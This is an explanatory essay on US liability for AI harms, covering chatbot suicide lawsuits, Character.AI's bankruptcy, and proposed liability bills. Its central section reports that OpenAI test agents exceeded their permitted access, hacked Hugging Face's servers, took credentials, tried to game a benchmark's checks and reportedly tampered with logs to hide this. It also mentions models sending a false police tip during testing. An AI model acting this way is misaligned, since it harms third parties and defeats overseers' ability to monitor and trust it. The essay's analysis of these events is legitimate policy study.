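The penalties in a state's lawsuit could be much larger than those in a family's, because states can seek a separate penalty for each violation. In October a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection law, Claims Journal reports. That is only about $580 per violation, and Meta plans to appeal. Texas wants $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026), so a million violations would cost $10 billion. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the Texas petition puts OpenAI's value at over $1.4 trillion, so a penalty as large as Meta's would be less than 2% of the company's value.

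The states also want judges to order changes at OpenAI. Texas is asking the court to ban minors from using ChatGPT and to require independent safety reviews. If the court agreed, a judge would be setting ex ante standards for one company, after a lawsuit that began with harm.

A settlement can also influence the standard of care when its terms are public, which Garcia's were not. In August 2026, Meta agreed in a settlement with public terms to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending claims by nearly every state. The measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If they do, the measures will become an industry custom that plaintiffs can cite against any company that lacks them.

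### What companies changed after being sued

Both chatbot companies made their products stricter for teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. In October 2025, a month after more families sued Character.AI, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

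The lawsuits probably contributed, given the timing, but companies faced other pressures too. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the following month. Newspapers had covered the deaths extensively. Character.AI had stopped rating its app as suitable for 12-year-olds by August 2024, before Garcia sued. The lawsuits' influence is clearest in Meta's case, because its settlement required the changes.

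How much safer the products became is also uncertain. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October 2026 that some of the protections in ChatGPT's teenage version didn't work as intended. But Fortune notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate that version.

Under US rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use an improvement a company made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. Otherwise a company might delay fixing a dangerous product until its lawsuits were over. But somebody later injured by a competitor's chatbot could point to the improvement as proof that a better design was practical. Each change therefore makes it harder for other companies to defend not making it, even if no court has ruled that it was necessary.

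### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Operating costs were probably the larger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing court papers, says the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

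A company in that position resembles the judgment-proof injurer in Shavell's model, because it may run out of money whether or not it loses in court.

In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, the company announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left "a shell of a company". She also wanted to hold the founders personally liable, and Conway gave her time to gather evidence on whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over them. The case settled before any court decided whether the people who had profited from the company could be made to pay its victims.

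An auction of Character.AI's app, brand and models in December 2026 drew a winning bid of over $32 million, about 1% of the value of the Google deal. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

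Some private lawsuits were still pending at the time of the auction. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses such suits against the bankrupt company. The company is also asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the buyer would get the app without responsibility for past injuries, and the families would have to claim against whatever money the old company had left.

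The families would normally be paid after the lenders who hold security and the lawyers and bankers handling the bankruptcy. The company's losses also come out of the same money, and at the August rate they would exceed $20 million between the filing and the end of December. Suppose $20 million remains, ordinary creditors are owed $50 million, and the families' claims are worth another $50 million. Everyone would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $1 million. The payout could be higher if the company has liability insurance, or close to zero if little money is left. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early court filings it examined about how the company will treat the lawsuits.

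The families may do better by suing Google, since Character Technologies' bankruptcy doesn't ordinarily protect other defendants. Conway had allowed Garcia's claims against Google to proceed on the theory that Google supplied a component of the app and knowingly helped the start-up distribute it. If higher courts accepted that theory, large technology companies would have a reason to check how safely start-ups use their models, and victims could sue a company able to pay.

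The sale also puts compensation in conflict with safety. A higher price for the app would leave more money for creditors, including injured families. But a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with the app's safety and privacy problems. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company built its models from data it had no right to use. The company says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. Delay would be expensive for the families, though, because the company may still be losing millions of dollars a month.

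### From repeated injuries to catastrophes

Courts have had unusually good evidence in these cases because the victims are identifiable, the conversations are on record, and the chatbot's maker is known. The injuries also resemble one another, so each lawsuit makes the next injury easier to foresee. After Garcia sued in 2024, no chatbot company could plausibly say that it had never considered the risk to suicidal teenagers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week that showed signs of suicidal planning. That many users is enough for the company to test which responses help.

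A court would have to rely much more on what developers had written beforehand if the case involved a kind of catastrophe that had never happened before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies describing dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they intend to apply if a model acquires them. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish such plans. If a developer released a model without a safeguard it had promised, and that omission led to a disaster, the victims would have a strong negligence case.

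But these policies are a weak basis for a standard of care, because potential defendants write them and can revise them. In the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every developer followed that approach, one reckless release could weaken customary safeguards across the industry. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still reject the lower standard if someone showed that a better precaution existed. In cases about suicidal teenagers, plaintiffs can point to parental alerts and age checks, but there is no equally clear precaution against a model that hides its intentions from its developers.

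Some of the states have nevertheless asked courts to intervene before such a disaster. Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that they were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This would let courts act before anyone gets hurt, but a judge would have to decide what counts as showing that a model is aligned, and neither regulators nor developers have a test for that.

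## The Hugging Face intrusion and the US case for liability instead of rules

The chatbot lawsuits are about what AI systems said to people, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. By September, senior US officials were arguing that liability would keep AI safer than new rules would. The intrusion is a good test of that argument because the agents did things that would be crimes if a person did them.

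### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of these tasks. Some agents gained unauthorized access to the internet and searched other companies' systems for solutions. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage.

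The intrusion did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the hidden answers, but they had found material online indicating that the test would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Nobody was injured, and Hugging Face's main loss was presumably the staff time spent on investigation and repairs.

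Reports differ on the number of agents, partly because they count different things. Chris Painter, who runs the AI evaluation group METR, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI's summary gives no total.

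Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own models until 20 July. It then told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later. If OpenAI had missed the connection or kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue. Painter testified that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs. Similar behavior could make the next case harder to trace.

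### Lawsuits, but no known payment

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious.

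California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming the hack on the company's lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Hugging Face had sued OpenAI or that OpenAI had paid it anything. The first public statement by OpenAI (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence. Hugging Face may have thought this help was worth more than a lawsuit against one of the most important companies in its industry.

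The lack of a damages claim is a problem for anyone who relies on liability to deter developers. In Shavell's model, a company that expects no lawsuit has no financial reason to take care. The intrusion is very close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, since it did modest harm but revealed a much larger danger. But his proposal also depends on lawsuits, because a jury can't award punitive damages to a victim who never sues. A state can sue without waiting for the victim, so Bonta's case may partly make up for the missing claim.

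OpenAI did bear other costs. It paused some training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These delays probably cost OpenAI far more than the intrusion cost Hugging Face. It's unclear how much OpenAI was responding to fear of lawsuits rather than to alarm at what had happened or concern for its reputation.

### The hacking laws and the missing intent

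Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). This would be easy to prove if a person had done what the agents did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment".

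But no employee directed the intrusion. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the current statute. One agent did describe the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, which would be powerful evidence of intent if an employee had written it. An AI system isn't a legal person, though, and a court probably wouldn't treat its reasoning as the company's state of mind.

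The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks this excuse won't work indefinitely. The first developer whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they might, but after several incidents no developer can. This is a good argument that the next intrusion would be careless, or even reckless, but a weaker one that the developer would have acted knowingly. Criminal law usually distinguishes between knowing that something will happen and knowing that it might. A company that runs a test with a 5% chance of a break-in is taking a risk, but it doesn't know that a break-in will follow.

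Kajunju's argument would be stronger if staff had watched the agents misbehave and let them continue. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI admits that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. It says the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. A court would have to decide whether a company knows what one of its teams has seen.

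LASST is suing under California's hacking law, which also applies to someone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access. It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Even if OpenAI can't use that defence, LASST must still prove that it acted knowingly. OpenAI may also argue that the newer law doesn't apply, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

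*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody might be liable under current law when an AI agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. That is a real possibility under the hacking laws, which require intent, but negligence doesn't require it.

### Whether OpenAI was negligent

A negligence claim over the intrusion would have an unusual advantage, because OpenAI has published a list of the precautions it didn't take. Unlike the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, OpenAI already had the equipment. Its software monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

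OpenAI could reply that its finding is about the system it was using in late August, after it had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The July version might have missed the warning signs.

OpenAI also found that the controls it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Leaving out those controls is easier to defend than leaving out monitoring, because the test was meant to find the most that the models could do, and the controls would have limited them. Monitoring wouldn't have, since a monitor can allow an agent to attack the practice software and raise the alarm only when it attacks somebody else.

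Under Learned Hand's formula, much would still depend on guesswork. Suppose monitoring the tests would have cost $2 million and prevented 80% of break-ins. If there was a 5% chance of a break-in costing other companies $20 million, monitoring would have prevented an expected loss of $800,000, so leaving it out would have been reasonable. If there was also a 1% chance of an attack that did $1 billion of damage, monitoring would have prevented another $8 million of expected loss, and leaving it out would have been negligent. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the larger attack, and nobody had a reliable estimate of its probability.

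### Losses that are only financial

Even a victim who can prove carelessness might not recover much. An article in Lawfare explains that negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and that the duty to avoid other kinds of harm is more limited. If a careless ship captain damages a bridge and the city has to close it, the city can recover the cost of repairs, but shops usually can't recover the sales they lost during the closure. Courts worry that there would be no limit to such claims.

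Hugging Face's servers presumably still worked after the intrusion, and much of its loss was probably staff time. The company could argue that the agents had interfered with its property, and a court might agree. Businesses that depend on Hugging Face would have a weaker claim. If the intrusion had taken the site down for a week, thousands of them might have lost money without being able to sue OpenAI.

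The federal and Californian hacking laws cover Hugging Face's losses most clearly, because they let victims sue for the cost of investigating a break-in. But they require knowledge or intent, so they may not apply to OpenAI's conduct. Negligence law could apply to that conduct, but it may not cover all the losses.

Ramakrishnan wants judges to close this gap. He would let people sue for economic or emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as breaking into a company's computers. He would also let such cases reach a jury on the model's behaviour alone, which would help victims when the developer doesn't publish a detailed report. But judges in each state would have to adopt these changes, and they can do so only when someone brings a suitable case.

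Product liability is even less promising here. Ohm mentioned it as a possible route for victims of AI agents, but Ramakrishnan lists internal use among its limits. OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage, so a court might well conclude there was no product. A publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part in the intrusion, but OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than customers get.

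At the hearing, Ohm urged senators to consider making developers strictly liable if their agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. That would help with some of the gravest cases, but it probably wouldn't cover the one that led to the hearing, since nobody was hurt and a website for sharing AI models isn't obviously critical infrastructure.

### When someone else is using the model

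OpenAI both built the agents and ran them, so it can't blame a customer. Liability will be harder to assign in most cases. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do.

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, which Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey in 2024, covers both harm that AI models cause themselves and harm that people cause by using them. The Hugging Face intrusion is the first kind. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described an example of the second kind to the Senate. An attacker used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system pointed the attacker towards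 the network that controlled the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

If a similar attack succeeded in the United States and did $10 million of damage to the utility's customers, they could sue the attacker, the AI developer for weak safeguards, or the utility for weak passwords. A jury might assign 60% of the blame to the attacker, 30% to the developer and 10% to the utility. If nobody could find the attacker, and state law made each defendant pay only its own share, the customers would recover $4 million. The developer would pay $3 million, even if better safeguards would have prevented the whole loss.

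Congress could settle some of these questions. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and a draft called the CLAIM Act are two proposals for doing so. Ohm said he would prefer clearer legislation to "a lot of confusing case law", Liu reported.

### The position of Bessent and Sacks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). He warned lawmakers not to exempt developers from liability. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, agrees that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules.

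*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent called the Hugging Face intrusion the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and said the government would not become a "liability shield". A safety researcher at Anthropic had recently put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at up to 10%. Bessent responded to such warnings by saying that the companies "can slow down any time they want to".

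President Trump went further, writing that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, and Trump described the commitments as "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

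### What the developers had asked for

The argument started with a request about competition law. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the leading developers to slow down together. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Bessent said that the companies wanted a liability shield. The waiver Amodei described would have let rivals discuss safety standards, but it would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing anyone.

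OpenAI had separately supported something much closer to what Bessent described. Wright cites an April report that the company backed an Illinois bill to protect developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Developers would owe the most in such cases. An official who wants to rely on liability has good reason to oppose such a bill, at least unless developers have to do something substantial in return.

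The two requests are connected because an industry that writes its own safety standards also influences what courts regard as reasonable care. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of antitrust waivers for AI companies. Sacks wrote that developers would appear to be blackmailing the public if they warned of extinction but wouldn't slow down until they got their preferred rules.

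OpenAI has responded to some of this. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't currently think a waiver was necessary and had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Altman told Fortune that governments should understand the technology and put guardrails around it. After he declined to appear at the Senate hearing, OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

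Bessent is right that any developer can slow down, but one that does so alone may lose customers and investors to rivals that don't, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement. Liability could help if it made recklessness expensive for all developers. The Hugging Face intrusion casts doubt on whether current law does that.

### Why courts might do better than regulators

The officials' position has a serious case behind it, and Hawley presented much of it to Gary Marcus and Altman at the Senate hearing in May 2023. To get around industry's capture of regulators, he proposed a new federal right to sue, individually or in large groups, so that the public would do the enforcing. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, but he agreed that clearer laws would be good.

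The Hugging Face intrusion provides a stronger argument for liability. Many proposed safety rules apply when a company releases a model, but OpenAI never meant to release the one that did most of the damage, so a law requiring tests before release would not have covered it. The duty to take reasonable care applies to a company's internal experiments as much as to its products, even if nobody foresaw what those experiments would be.

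OpenAI also knew far more than any official could have. Its staff saw the first signs in late May, and it had the logs, the monitoring software and the power to stop the tests. A regulator would probably have learned about the danger only when OpenAI reported it. A company that expects to pay for an intrusion has a reason to make sure such warnings reach someone who can act on them.

Marcus also said that lawsuits would be too slow. Hawley asked whether they would really be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways they would. Hawley had a point, since he was still announcing plans for legislation more than three years later. He also argued that a lawsuit can be useful before it finishes because the threat alone is powerful, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

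### What Marcus and the lawyers reply

A $100 billion lawsuit would certainly get a company's attention, but ordinary damages depend on what the victim lost, and Hugging Face lost far less than that. To make a small accident that expensive, legislators would have to create large penalties or adopt something like Weil's punitive damages. Existing liability law applied throughout the events of July and didn't lead OpenAI to monitor its tests. Supporters of liability can fairly answer that the law was too uncertain to have much effect, but that is an argument for changing the law rather than relying on it as it stands.

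Marcus makes a similar point in response to Sacks, quoting the investor Mark Cuban, who said that liability for AI depends on either new laws or agreement on how to apply the old ones. In 2023, Marcus had told Hawley that it wasn't clear how copyright law applied to AI, or whether Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, also covered AI companies. He now says that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation. That goes too far, because courts can already deal with a chatbot that misstates a refund policy. His claim is closer to the truth for autonomous agents, because lawyers can't agree on which law applies to them.

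Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official whom Marcus quotes, says other powerful industries have government standards, checks that companies meet them, investigations of incidents, and liability. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside experts. It deserves credit for how much it published, but a victim's ability to prove negligence shouldn't depend on how candid the defendant chooses to be.

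Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who defended a federal ban on state AI laws, argued that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to enforce liability consistently, according to a post by LawAI. Liability is also open to lobbying, because a company that can influence a regulator can also ask a legislature to limit what it has to pay. The Illinois bill is an example.

The gap in rules about releasing models is also fixable. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, recommended to the Senate that independent evaluators test models throughout their development, and that developers monitor them during training and internal use. A rule requiring developers to monitor hacking tests would have been cheap for OpenAI to follow, and wouldn't have required any official to define a safe model. But such a rule looks obvious mainly in hindsight, and someone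 writing rules in 2025 might have missed it.

Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee objected instead that rules could help China overtake the United States. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. If the Republicans' objection is sound, it also counts against strong liability, because large damages would slow American developers too, and American victims would struggle to collect from Chinese developers.

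### The warning of 9 October

The administration soon asked for more than liability. On 9 October, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. It said that delay and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but Eastland describes the threatened consequences as unspecified.

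A demand for immediate disclosure is a rule for how companies behave, even if no agency has written it into a regulation, and liability tends to undermine it. Ohm could compare the Hugging Face reports to a confession because OpenAI had published so much. If the reports led to a very large court award, lawyers at other developers would probably advise them to write less down, as lawyers for hacked companies already do. Senator Andy Kim told the hearing that many incidents with AI agents may never become public. In November, the White House itself advised easing liability in return for disclosure.

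## Bills that would make AI developers pay for harm

Officials who prefer liability to new rules mostly want to rely on existing law, but several American legislators have drafted bills to change it. The bills differ mainly on whether a developer should still pay if it took reasonable care, but also on which kinds of harm count and who can sue.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed the best-known early attempt, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

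People argued for months about whether the state should be able to act before anyone got hurt. An early version of the bill let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer for a violation that had caused no harm. Anthropic wanted the state to wait for a catastrophe and then ask whether a poor safety plan had contributed to it. The final version allowed penalties only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could still ask a judge to order a company to comply.

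That compromise made sense for damage a company could pay for. But the state would have had to recognise the danger of an engineered epidemic in time to prevent it, which is hard without a reliable safety test. The penalties were also small. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power for training, or $10 million if it had spent $100 million, although the attorney general could also seek damages.

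Opponents rightly complained that nobody could say what reasonable care meant for a frontier model, but developers already owed the same vague duty under ordinary negligence law. The bill gave courts slightly more guidance by listing four things to consider: the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A court could check whether a developer had followed its plan without knowing how to make a model safe, but judging the plan's quality would have been much harder.

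Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, even though smaller models might be just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### The disclosure laws that followed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

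IAPP's *A view from DC* describes both as transparency laws. It adds that the Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, a bill that also requires audits by independent outsiders.

The California and New York laws mostly avoid the question that caused trouble for SB 1047. Each company writes its own safety plan, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish or follow the plan. Under California's SB 53, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Neither law gives victims of an AI accident a new right to sue, so they still have to prove negligence. Showing that the company broke a promise in its published plan would help them do that.

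### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify every AI system as a product. That would settle one of the questions in the Garcia case over Character.AI. Besides injuries and property damage, the bill covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, which negligence law often excludes.

A victim could win in four ways. The first three are to show that the developer designed the system carelessly, was careless about instructions or warnings, or broke an explicit promise about the product. Under the fourth, the developer would be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had "exercised all possible care". This rule covers misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

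A victim would usually have to prove careless design by identifying a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger. The parents of a suicidal teenager might point to a system that alerts parents. But somebody harmed by a model that hid its intentions might be unable to suggest an alternative, because nobody knows how to prevent that reliably. The bill makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, but Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill doesn't define the term.

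The strict rule doesn't require an alternative design, but the bill gives no test for deciding what else makes a model defective. If a criminal uses prompts to get past a model's safeguards, one jury might call that a defect and another might call it an unavoidable limitation of today's models. Only the first jury would hold the developer liable, even if the developer had been equally careful in both cases.

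Another clause would help victims who can't inspect the model by letting a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. If an AI system drove a warehouse robot into a worker, the worker might not have to explain what had gone wrong inside the system. The clause would be less useful after an unprecedented accident, because nobody would know what ordinarily causes that kind of accident.

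The bill would also work alongside any safety standards that Congress or an agency adopted. A product that broke a standard would be defective with respect to the danger the standard addressed. Complying with a standard would help the developer's defence but would not guarantee that the developer won the case. Safe-harbour bills would give companies more protection for complying.

Companies might not be able to sue under the bill. Its definition of a claimant is broad enough to include them, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general. A judge might treat this as a drafting mistake, since the heading of the section on developers' duties refers to harm to a "business or consumer". If the judge did not, a bank that lost millions because of a faulty model would have to rely on state law.

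Like existing product liability law, the bill probably would not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because a victim who challenges a design must show that it was unsafe when the developer sold or distributed the product.

If a developer can't pay, or a court has no power over it, the bill would let victims collect the same damages from the business that deployed the developer's system. This would give businesses a reason to check whether their suppliers could pay for an accident. But a hospital that licensed a diagnostic tool from a start-up could have to pay all the damages the start-up owed. Its right to recover that money from the start-up would be worth little if the start-up were bankrupt.

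Developers also couldn't use contracts to limit this liability unreasonably, which might invalidate clauses like OpenAI's cap of 12 months' fees.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objected to basing a federal law on the claim that chatbots had caused teenagers' deaths, since no court had yet found a developer liable for such a death. That is a reasonable point about the bill's preamble, but legislators don't need a verdict to decide who should pay for a type of accident.

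### The Hawley-Murphy hacking bill

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is hard to use against developers of AI agents because it requires proof of knowledge.

A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a US senator's bill with separate liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. State attorneys general could bring cases along with the federal government.

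OpenAI would struggle to deny knowledge under this bill, because it was running the agents through a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face. The case would then depend on whether it was reasonable to run that test without the monitoring OpenAI used elsewhere.

Under the "should have known" standard, a developer that never tested its agents for hacking ability could still be liable if a sensible company would have tested them. Roll Call described Hawley's plan slightly differently, as liability for "reckless" design. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer that hadn't tested its agents might escape liability under that standard.

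The threat of criminal charges also helps with the judgment-proof problem, because a company's bankruptcy doesn't protect its chief executive from prison. Murphy said that executives could go to jail if their products caused damage. But the threat of prison could make executives even more reluctant to let employees write down what they find. It also does nothing about catastrophes that happen despite reasonable precautions.

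### Liability without fault

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether a negligence standard is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger they pose to others. Two 2026 proposals would remove the requirement to prove negligence.

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Later that month, Weil argued for changing the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

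The other proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for states to adopt. It would declare frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property
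- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Victims could sue individually or as a group, and the state could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involved critical infrastructure.

The 100 deaths can come from separate incidents over 12 months and across all of a developer's models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 suicides in a year, which would make its developer strictly liable for every one. But the first family to sue would have to show that the company's models had caused at least 99 other deaths, and the families of those other people would hold most of the evidence.

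The $1 billion threshold creates a similar difficulty. A shopkeeper with $20,000 of damage would have to prove that the total damage to everyone exceeded $1 billion. If the total was $950 million, she would have to prove negligence instead. Lawyers would also argue about whether stolen money or lost sales count as "damage to property". A threshold based only on the developer's size would avoid these disputes, but it would extend strict liability to everyday harm.

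The bill covers only developers that have carried out at least one training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, although according to the institute's summary the threshold applies to each model. A large developer that had passed the threshold would therefore be strictly liable for a dangerous model trained with much less computing power, while a smaller company that had never done such a run would not be strictly liable for the same model.

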